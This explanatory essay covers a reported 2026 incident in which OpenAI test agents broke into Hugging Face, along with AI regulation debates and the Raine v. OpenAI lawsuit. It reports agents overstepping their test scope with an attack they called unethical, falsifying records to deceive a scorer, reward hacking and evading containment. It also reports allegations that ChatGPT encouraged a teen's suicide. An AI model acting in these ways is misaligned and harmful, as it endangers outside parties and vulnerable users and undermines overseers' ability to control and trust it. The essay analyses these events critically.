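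Klonick calls this criti-hype, Vinsel's word for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about its product and so advertises it. The campaigners at ControlAI fit the description because they took the break-in as proof that superintelligent AI is dangerous and renewed their call for an international ban on developing it. Klonick extends the term to a company that tells an unflattering story about itself in the same awed tone. Both lead listeners to believe that the machine is extraordinarily powerful.

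Whether that belief is a mistake depends on the machine. In NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, said this was the most autonomy anyone had seen from a language model in a hacking operation. Wijk and colleagues later found that the agents had worked together to reach goals that no single agent of similar ability was likely to reach. OpenAI benefited from people hearing this, but it wasn't much of an exaggeration, so the charge of hype is weaker here than it was for the TaskRabbit story.

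The charge that OpenAI shifted the blame has more support. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the work on military AI in *Mind the Gap*, was a safety engineer at OpenAI until 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group. She told an interviewer that calling the models "rogue" was a "convenient framing" for OpenAI, because it made them seem unstoppable and excused a company that had neglected basic engineering. Hutchins also thought the press had missed the real story, that OpenAI had weakened its models' guardrails, put the models in a poorly isolated environment and not watched them closely enough to stop them.

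Even people who campaign about extinction risk made this complaint. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute asked people to imagine a chemical company announcing that an especially potent product had eaten through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood. He said that people would demand accountability and nobody would admire the chemical.

OpenAI disclosed in its first announcement that it had reduced the safeguards, which is the fact Khlaaf and Hutchins relied on. But the announcement was flattering to OpenAI in places. In it, OpenAI said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. According to the August timeline, the alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

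The August documents also contained much better evidence of carelessness than the critics had in July. In late May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and restarted its tests, but the leaders who handled the repair did not understand how widely the agents were communicating. For these tests, OpenAI had not switched on its software that scans models' written reasoning for signs of trouble. It calculated that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

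These admissions are credible because they could help people who sue OpenAI. They are also almost the only public evidence of how careless the company was. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, but they agreed with OpenAI to study what the agents did, mostly in one week of July. Their independent check supports the claim that the models misbehaved. It did not cover the earlier incidents in training, how OpenAI handled its own inquiry, or its plans to fix things.

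### Did the models go rogue?

Several experts thought that the models had simply done what they were asked or built to do. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American that the agent did what it was asked to do, by cheating. The computer scientist Cal Newport argued that systems in this kind of test are built to break through restrictions, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness.

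But OpenAI had asked the agents to attack practice targets, and Hugging Face was not one of them. The agents often acknowledged the difference in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway, partly because they thought it would help the other agents. Of the 533 agents active on their shared message board during the main attack, over 90 percent quickly took part. A few refused, and OpenAI quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical". An agent that describes a limit and then crosses it is pursuing an aim its developer did not want, which is misalignment.

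Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University said in *OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face* (Nolan, 2026) that the models had never abandoned the goal they were given. He was more concerned about a model that pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another, and he saw no sign of deception here. But the investigation a month later found that at least a fifth of the agents studied had shown clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained small falsifications. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

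Khlaaf's technical explanation fits this evidence better than Woodward's does. In comments reported by Common Dreams, she blamed faulty reward functions, the rules used to score a model's behaviour during training. OpenAI later found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for getting round their restrictions during training, which may have made them more likely to do so in the test. Researchers have long regarded badly chosen rewards as a cause of misalignment, so although Khlaaf rejected the word "rogue", she was describing misalignment caused by human error.

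Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, told NPR that the system had followed specific instructions and that switching off safeguards was a human decision. It is undisputed that the safeguards were switched off, but without the exact wording of the instructions, it is harder to judge how far the agents strayed from them.

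### Responsibility without full control

Newton replied to the critics that developers can be responsible for models they do not fully control. Newton thought the attack showed both OpenAI's responsibility and its lack of full control, because the company had left its models unattended for days and the models had then gone to extreme lengths to reach an objective. Newton agreed that talk of a model's intentions can absolve the people who built it, but thought many critics argued about words to avoid thinking about the danger.

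Newton opens his column by disclosing that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a close competitor of OpenAI. Anthropic gains when a rival looks careless, and also when people believe that advanced models are powerful and need careful developers. Readers therefore have reason to look for support elsewhere, and there is plenty. Wijk and colleagues documented the models' behaviour, and OpenAI admitted most of the lapses.

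Newton was less convincing about the milder charge. He granted that OpenAI might benefit from presenting a security failure as proof of its models' abilities, but doubted that the benefit could outweigh the risk of having models that attack other companies. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks OpenAI wanted the break-in, but it doesn't answer Klonick, who was writing about how the company described the break-in afterwards, when it was too late to avoid the risk.

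Critics usually accuse companies of shifting blame when they point to misuse, because a company can then blame its users. The Hugging Face case shows that a company can also blame the model by pointing to misalignment. Johannes Klingebiel, a researcher at a German media lab, paraphrased OpenAI's message as "it's not us to blame, it's the model". This excuse may even help a company legally. Hutchins noted that the law on hacking with AI is unclear, and that the offence lies in *knowingly* breaking into a system. A company whose staff didn't know about the break-in is in a better position on that point, but their ignorance would count against it if Hugging Face sued for negligence.

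The excuse works only if people assume that a harm nobody intended is nobody's fault. Krueger objected to the word "accident" for this reason in 2023. The Uber crash is a close parallel, because people first blamed the machine there too. OpenAI moved away from the excuse in its August account, which says that the incident should never have happened and lists the company's own failures. But the account also calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world and predicts that other developers' models will soon be as capable, which makes OpenAI's lapse look more like everyone's problem.

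### Shutdown powers, audits and liability

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu's office justified the bill in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) by saying that GPT-5.6 Sol had gone rogue and escaped. But the text of the House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is date-stamped 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything, so the sponsors had not written it in response to the incident.

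The bill would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so after a serious incident. Developers would have to report such incidents within 15 days. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

The Act might not have applied to the incident its sponsors used to promote it. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", where red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A government lawyer could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that this one stopped being controlled once the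 agents reached Hugging Face.

A shutdown power would also not have addressed OpenAI's problem, which was that it took more than a week to notice that something was wrong. The company was able to stop its tests, and it began doing so on 19 July, once it noticed. The government could not have ordered a shutdown before anyone had traced the attack to OpenAI, and the bill's 15-day deadline starts only when the company becomes aware of an incident.

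Klonick therefore thinks Congress was basing regulation on the story OpenAI had told. A kill switch looks like the answer if the danger is a machine too powerful to contain, but if it is a company that cuts corners, Congress should require independent audits of how developers contain and test their models, security standards for those tests, prompt incident reports, and compensation for outsiders who are harmed. Klonick also argues that the government already has a kill switch, because in June it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most powerful models. Lieu draws the opposite lesson from that episode, saying that officials had to improvise with a trade rule that left them no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown.

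Other critics also wanted more scrutiny of OpenAI. Khlaaf argued that if outside inspectors can examine nuclear plants and aircraft without revealing trade secrets, they can examine AI developers too. The advocacy group Public Citizen, in its *Congressional Open Letter* (2026), traced the incident to decisions OpenAI made while developing and testing its system. Common Dreams reported that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI called for a federal agency to investigate AI companies.

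Klonick goes too far in claiming that fear of runaway AI systematically leads to the wrong rules. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute described the incident in the terms Klonick distrusts, saying that "the AI itself was the attacker", but he concluded that the government needs to see what companies are building and what their most advanced systems are doing. Chaudhry demanded accountability from OpenAI in July and endorsed the Kill Switch Act the same week. The two remedies are compatible, since audits could reveal a failure in time for someone to use the switch.

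In late November the Act was still in committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. He was also drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

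## Safety laws and the charge of regulatory capture, 2023 to 2026

Bills like Lieu's put new duties on the largest AI developers, but critics often object that large developers want such bills. Critics have accused Anthropic in particular of seeking regulatory capture through rules that would burden its smaller rivals. Readers can test this charge against the laws, which set out who must comply and what compliance costs, without guessing at executives' private beliefs.

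### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle supplied the theory behind the charge. In 1976 he joined an American government council that reviewed proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but many of them already knew it. He was more surprised that some people in the regulated industries didn't object to costly rules and feared he might get rid of them.

Yandle explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they disapprove of drinking. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because they profit when their legal competitors have to close for the day. The Baptists give the laws a respectable public purpose.

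A safety law could protect a large AI company in the same way if it imposed a fixed cost. If compliance cost every developer $5 million a year, a start-up with $50 million in revenue would spend a tenth of it, while a company with $65 billion would spend less than a hundredth of one percent. Simple, uniform rules hurt small firms most, but Yandle noticed that regulators like them because they are easy to enforce and have "a false ring of fairness".

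Yandle's theory explains how a law gets support, but it doesn't show that the law is bad. Sunday closing might reduce drunkenness even while it enriches bootleggers. A company's support for a law doesn't prove capture either, since the law also has to hurt the company's competitors more than the company itself. Yandle called his own theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

### Andreessen's version

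Marc Andreessen applied the theory to AI in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, on the website of his investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He argued that sincere believers in AI's dangers were giving cover to companies that wanted protection from competition. He cited the Dodd-Frank Act as a precedent. Congress passed it after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but Andreessen said the big banks had co-opted the reform and were now much larger.

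Andreessen also stretched the theory by counting as a bootlegger anyone paid by a university, think tank or activist group to criticise AI. In Yandle's theory, bootleggers profit from the law itself. Paid critics may profit from public alarm, but a law on AI developers wouldn't shield them from any competitor. By Andreessen's standard, anyone paid by an investment firm to praise AI would also count as a bootlegger.

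He conceded that attacking people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer. He called the idea of misalignment a "category error", writing that AI is mathematics and code that people own and control, and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also asked what evidence could prove the fear wrong.

Whether a system is alive doesn't determine what it will do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were code that OpenAI owned but did not have under control. His question about evidence is better. Researchers can test whether today's models pursue aims that nobody wanted, but no current test can show what a far more capable system would do.

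Andreessen accepted that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments would use AI to do harm. He thought the police could deal with this under existing laws, with help from defensive AI. He saw China overtaking the West as the greatest risk, and argued that America should build AI as fast as it could to prevent this.

None of these remedies restricts the companies that Andreessen's firm invests in. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) pointed out that early investors like him stood to gain more than almost anyone from the technology. He also attributed the danger to hostile users and a foreign rival, not to developers. A critic could therefore accuse him of shifting blame as easily as he accused others of hype, though the accusation wouldn't show that he was wrong about criminals or China.

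Andreessen was vague about who the bootleggers were. He said on a podcast that big companies wanted a "government-protected cartel", but his firm's spokesperson declined to give examples when Fortune (2023) asked which companies he meant.

### Sacks accuses Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said it was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. Yann LeCun of Meta made a similar accusation the next month, over Anthropic's report of Chinese cyber-espionage.

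According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, the quarrel seems to have begun with Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law on advanced AI safety. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company would have preferred a national standard and had backed the state law only because Congress had failed to act. He compared the law's disclosure rules to food and medicine labels, and said that simple rules could benefit everyone if they had thresholds to protect start-ups.

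Few of the people who joined the dispute were neutral. Nolan (2025) reported in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Hoffman, a well-known investor, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and that his firm owned part of it. Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks's criticism, ran the rival developer xAI. Sacks is himself a professional investor in the kind of company he said he was defending.

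### Whom the laws cover

Three state bills distinguish large developers from small ones with a threshold of 10^26 computing operations used in training a model.

| Bill | Developers with the main duties | Main duties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 | Those that spent over $100 million training a model above the computing threshold | Safety plan, ability to shut the model down, outside audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |
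| California's SB 53 | Those above the computing threshold with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Those above the computing threshold with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

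Developers that pass the computing threshold but earn less also have some lighter duties under SB 53, such as publishing basic information about a new model and reporting serious incidents. A start-up that has never trained a model that large has no duties under the law.

The cost therefore falls mainly on companies like Anthropic. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) cites a report that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, 130 times the threshold. Fines under SB 53 reach $1 million per violation, which is trivial for such a company. New York also charges large developers for the office that will supervise them. Sacks's claim that Anthropic was burdening start-ups is mostly wrong about SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

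Sacks had a better point about the other state laws. Anthropic fought a proposed ten-year federal ban on state regulation of AI. The ban would have stopped states from regulating small companies as well as large ones, so Anthropic's opposition helped preserve laws that may lack SB 53's exemptions. Sacks argued that a "patchwork" of state rules would slow American companies in their race with China. Start-ups have fewer lawyers than large companies to keep track of those rules.

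A subtler version of the charge is that Anthropic wanted to burden its large rivals. It had published its own safety policy since 2023, so SB 53 required others to do something Anthropic already did. Anthropic was also the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, which fits this version better than the claim that the law protected all the large companies from newcomers. But a safety framework costs little to write compared with these companies' revenues, so the advantage can't have been large.

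People who worry about misuse have a reason to want SB 53 even if they don't share the fear of misalignment that Andreessen ridiculed. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes both a model that gives expert help with a biological weapon (misuse) and a model that evades its developer's control (misalignment).

### What the thresholds do not rule out

A revenue threshold stops protecting a small company once the company outgrows it. A developer whose revenue rises from $499 million to $501 million takes on the full set of duties at once. Under SB 53 this hardly matters, since even $5 million in compliance costs would be about 1 percent of the developer's revenue. It would matter more if the duties included long delays or a requirement to get permission before training a model.

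Which developers a law covers also depends on what its threshold measures. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used training spending, so it could have covered a well-funded start-up with no sales. The amended version uses revenue, which exempts such a start-up from the main duties. Computing thresholds also become outdated. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford 10^26 operations, and as training methods improve, a dangerous model may need fewer.

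Legislators can also change the thresholds later. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which developers the law covers. The department might recommend covering more firms or fewer. A company seeking regulatory capture could therefore support a generous exemption at first and lobby to narrow it once the law was in place. Nothing in the laws shows that Anthropic plans to do this, but the exemptions don't prevent it.

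The exemptions also don't help a small company that builds its product on someone else's open-weight model. If a law made large developers reluctant to publish their models' parameters, that company would lose its supply of models even though it was exempt from reporting. Amodei has said he wants rules that leave room for open-weight models while dealing with their particular risks. Whether the rules would do both depends on details that his critics reasonably want to see.

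### What the companies supported and paid for

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should create an agency to license the most capable AI models. The following year, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and said such rules should come from the federal government. After SB 53 passed in 2025, the company said it could "live with" the law. OpenAI's warnings were thus much stronger than its support for actual laws. If Altman had wanted regulation to keep out competitors, he could have supported SB 1047.

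Meta and Andreessen's firm also opposed SB 1047. In July 2024 Anthropic said it would support the bill only if legislators removed a proposed state agency and limited the state's power to penalise developers before any harm had occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic seems to have wanted rules it could accept, since a company seeking a barrier to entry would have had little reason to weaken the bill.

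Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the most expensive models, and smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. His objection is the opposite of Sacks's. Exempting small developers to avoid capture leaves their models unregulated, but covering them gives the large companies an advantage.

The companies and their investors then began to spend heavily on elections. They used super PACs, political action committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't give the money to candidates. One of these, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million committed by backers including Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Its first target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on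 state elections. That month Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules.

In *The Precautionary Empire*, a16z says it entered politics because advocacy groups help incumbents keep out newcomers, and it wanted "builders" to be able to compete. But Meta, one of the industry's largest incumbents, was spending on the same side as a16z. By early 2026, Meta and Leading the Future had together committed more than eight times as much as Anthropic had donated.

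This spending is better evidence of what each company wants than speeches are, because it costs money. It shows that Anthropic wanted safety laws and that Meta wanted to stop strict ones. It is weaker evidence of their motives, because Anthropic would give $20 million if it feared its own technology but might also do so if it expected the laws to hurt its competitors.

### From the employees' letter to Amodei's plan

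In 2026 the argument moved from disclosure to stronger controls. Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that he wanted mandatory tests for dangers from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Regulatory capture is a poor explanation for the letter. Employees who own shares could lose money if development slows, and the signatories acted more than six weeks before their chief executives made a similar call. But signing carries little risk when a thousand colleagues also sign, and a slowdown that preserved their employer's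 lead might protect the value of their shares. The letter is therefore better evidence that staff are worried than the executives' statements are that executives are worried, but it isn't an independent check on the models.

In August, on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture and said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driver-licensing offices notorious for long queues. He predicted that models would wait in line for approval while China faced no such limits.

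Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. He cited exemptions based on revenue, spending on training or a model's capability. That is a fair description of SB 53. Kahn agreed with Amodei, noting that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, though he admitted that big chains find the rules easier to follow. But restaurants don't need a regulator's approval for each new dish, so his example applies better to laws like SB 53 than to the licensing that Sacks feared.

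On 12 September, Amodei called on the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he acknowledged that Anthropic's advocacy had brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace.

Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without asking for anything in return. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he preferred product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, to having officials approve models. His challenge is a good test of sincerity, because a company that wants only safety can slow down by itself. But a company that fears less careful rivals has an honest reason to ask for a rule that binds everyone.

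Sacks also told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reported that he went further and suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose departure had prompted the new calls for reform. Supporting that accusation requires messages or witnesses, because the text of a law can't confirm a secret plan.

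Some critics who wanted regulation also distrusted Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Both arguments concern who should write the rules, and both could be right even if Amodei's warning were entirely sincere.

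*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposed laws with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can be used to improve AI, and a way to pace the most advanced models. Under the plan, the government could block a training run as well as a release, and a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

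Sacks again called Amodei's plan regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quote Sacks's argument that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. This is Yandle's mechanism, and it would be a serious objection if the law covered those models. But Amodei aimed the plan at frontier developers, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, says Amodei wants to strengthen laws like SB 53 and New York's. If Congress kept those laws' thresholds, most makers of small custom models would be exempt.

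The objection is stronger for a company trying to join the leaders. Parekh describes the power to stop a training run as close to a licence to train. A newcomer that has borrowed heavily to buy chips may not survive a long wait for permission, while Anthropic could keep selling its existing models. The 60- to 90-day wait might instead help followers catch up. Anthropic's voluntary version applies only to models that advance the frontier, so a law with the same limit would hold back the leader.

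Two other parts of the plan are hard to explain as capture. Companies that ask for regulation often hope that following the rules will protect them from lawsuits and that one federal law will replace fifty state laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei rejecting both, writing that compliance should not protect a company from liability and that states should be free in most areas to go further than Congress. Amodei also accepted the liability that Sacks had recommended in September, but argued that it wasn't enough alone.

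Amodei does have an interest in the plan unrelated to start-ups. The government used export controls against Anthropic in June, and he wants a defined administrative process so that officials don't make arbitrary or secret decisions about which models to block. A company that expects the government to interfere anyway would sensibly prefer clear rules, whether or not it also fears its own models.

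OpenAI made a more limited proposal the same day. Altman and Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes compared with people, which developers would raise only after proving that their safeguards work. According to Parekh, they named no role for government and no means of enforcement. Brockman had earlier helped fund a campaign against a sponsor of state safety laws. That funding and the proposal are consistent in that neither would put a regulator in charge of OpenAI.

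Other critics complained that Amodei had asked for too little. Anthropic promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors, far less than the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wanted companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiated an international agreement. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in starting to train its next model is a larger sacrifice than the 14-day wait, and so better evidence that the company is sincere.

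If the executives called for regulation to obtain protective rules, they had not succeeded. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act, and VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks later. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that lawmakers and officials in Washington had come to see AI's leaders as a political liability. This failure doesn't rule out a self-serving motive, but executives who kept repeating the warnings that autumn were hurting themselves politically.

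In November more than two dozen sources told an Axios reporter that unease was growing at the leading developers. Summarising these accounts in *AI employees sound alarm*, Allen (2026) wrote that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely, and that several thought executives were out of touch with the danger. Such criticism of their own executives is hard to explain as advertising, especially when some employees want their company to stop training new models.

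### What Anthropic tells investors

Readers can also test Anthropic's warnings against its filing to sell shares, which the company made public in October 2026. American securities law punishes companies that mislead investors about important facts, so a company that called its models dangerous in public statements but safe in its filing would be taking a serious legal risk.

The law is much less useful for catching exaggeration. Companies list every danger they can think of in these filings, because an investor who loses money can't easily sue over a disclosed risk. A warning that Anthropic might lose control of its models would show consistency, but an executive who privately thought the danger remote would also have good reason to include it. Leaving it out would be more telling, because the omission would be hard to reconcile with Amodei's essays.

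Karpf notes that before the share sale Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Only an extraordinarily capable technology could earn so much, and Amodei also assumes in his warnings that AI will soon be that capable. The sales pitch and the warnings are therefore consistent, as they would be if Amodei were sincere, but also if the hype charge were true.

Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent to $98.85 on the morning the November plan was announced, after falling below their initial price of $83 the week before, according to Reuters figures cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Investors may have expected the rules to hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, as Sacks would predict. They may equally have expected Congress to ignore the plan, or thought that a more careful company was less likely to cause an expensive disaster.

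## Misuse as a legal defence: Raine v. OpenAI

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the death of their son Adam, a high school student in California who had died by suicide that April, aged 16. Part of OpenAI's answer was that Adam had misused ChatGPT, an explanation that could save the company a lot of money.

### What the family alleges

Adam started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024, according to his parents' *First Amended Complaint*. Within months he was telling it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. His parents allege that the chatbot validated those thoughts, discouraged him from telling his family about them and gave him information that helped him plan his death.

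The Raines blame the product's design more than any single reply. They say OpenAI built GPT-4o, the model Adam was using, to make people emotionally dependent on it. The model remembered intimate details, imitated human sympathy, agreed with users and kept conversations going. They say OpenAI cut months of safety testing to release it ahead of competitors such as Google.

The most specific allegation concerns OpenAI's instructions to its models. ChatGPT at first refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly replaced the refusal with instructions to let users feel heard, never to "change or quit the conversation", and not to encourage self-harm. The Raines call this a contradiction, because the model had to keep talking about self-harm without reinforcing it. In February 2025 OpenAI allegedly took self-harm off its list of prohibited content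 and asked the model to take extra care instead.

Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and his parents connect the increase to the February change. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, since a person in worsening distress might have talked to the chatbot more anyway. The family's lawyers give two dates for the end of the refusal rule, May 2024 in one passage and February 2025 in another. If the earlier date is right, the rule had ended before Adam began using ChatGPT regularly.

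OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. The Raines say that no system ended the conversation or alerted his parents, though ChatGPT did cut off requests for copyrighted material. Fortune (2025) reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and the chatbot 1,275 times. That comparison is limited evidence, because a reply urging someone to call a crisis line may also mention suicide.

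### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It said that, to the extent that anything caused the death, a cause was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Futurism quotes the full sentence.

OpenAI relied partly on its rules, arguing that Adam should not have used ChatGPT without his parents' consent or bypassed its protective measures (Davies, 2025, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused teenager's suicide, claims 16-year-old misused chatbot*). PolitiFact noted that the terms of use also forbid using the chatbot for suicide or self-harm.

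OpenAI also disputed that ChatGPT caused the death. It said the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It added that he had told ChatGPT he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it.

In its public statement *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the family had quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, so at first the public couldn't judge whether the context helped. In December the company added that the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed. This suggests that the Raines weren't afraid of a fuller record, although it doesn't show what that record contains.

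Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, said OpenAI had ignored the most damaging facts, including the rushed testing and the two changes to its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Much of what the two sides say could be true, since a chatbot could point someone to help a hundred times and still encourage him in other conversations. Counts of referrals or flagged messages can't settle which mattered more, so a jury would have to read the exchanges.

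### Why the word matters in law

*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs in *Raine* and similar cases are applying familiar legal doctrines to a new kind of product. The two doctrines are strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care, and negligence, which applies only if it did not.

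The Raines' complaint sets out two ways to prove that a design is defective under California law. Either the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it "in an intended or reasonably foreseeable manner", or the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. Because the first test covers "foreseeable" uses, a manufacturer must plan for some uses it never intended. For example, a chair maker that knows people stand on chairs to change light bulbs can't escape blame for a flimsy chair by saying it was meant only for sitting.

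Misuse can still be a complete defence in California, but only if the manufacturer proves that the misuse was too extraordinary to reasonably foresee and should therefore count as the only cause of the harm.

A more modest defence is comparative fault, in which the jury divides responsibility between the parties and reduces the damages to match. If a jury valued a loss at $10 million and assigned 30 percent of the fault to the user, the manufacturer would pay $7 million. Jurors judge a teenager's conduct by what a reasonably careful person of the same age would have done. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide* lists comparative fault among OpenAI's defences. The company also invoked Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. It is unclear whether that law covers text that a company's own software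 generates.

OpenAI's list of adjectives therefore combines claims that the law treats differently. If Adam broke the terms of use, his use was unauthorised, but it wasn't necessarily unforeseeable. The terms are evidence that it was foreseeable, because a company has little reason to forbid something it doesn't expect anyone to do. OpenAI had also written instructions for conversations about self-harm, built software to detect them and trained ChatGPT to refer people to help. The hundred referrals may help OpenAI argue that ChatGPT did not cause the death, but they make it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen how Adam would use it.

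The rule about parental consent has a similar weakness. According to the Raines, minors could open ChatGPT accounts without an age check or their parents' consent, and a company that doesn't check can expect minors to sign up. OpenAI's best reply is probably the narrower claim that it foresaw distressed teenagers using ChatGPT, but not that one would get round the safeguards the way Adam allegedly did. Whether that is plausible depends on how easily he did it and how many others had done the same.

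OpenAI has also disputed whether it could have foreseen harm in a case where the user attacked other people. A woman has sued the company in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's response that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. OpenAI would find it harder to claim ignorance about Adam, because its own software had flagged his messages.

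### Where the lawsuits stand

No jury has yet weighed these arguments in the Raines' case. On 3 February 2026 a judge joined it to 11 other lawsuits over ChatGPT, to be heard together in San Francisco. The Superior Court of California's *Order re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) records that OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order also paused every case until a new judge could take charge. The pause may have suited OpenAI, but other families had asked for the cases to be joined, so the company's support is poor evidence that it was stalling.

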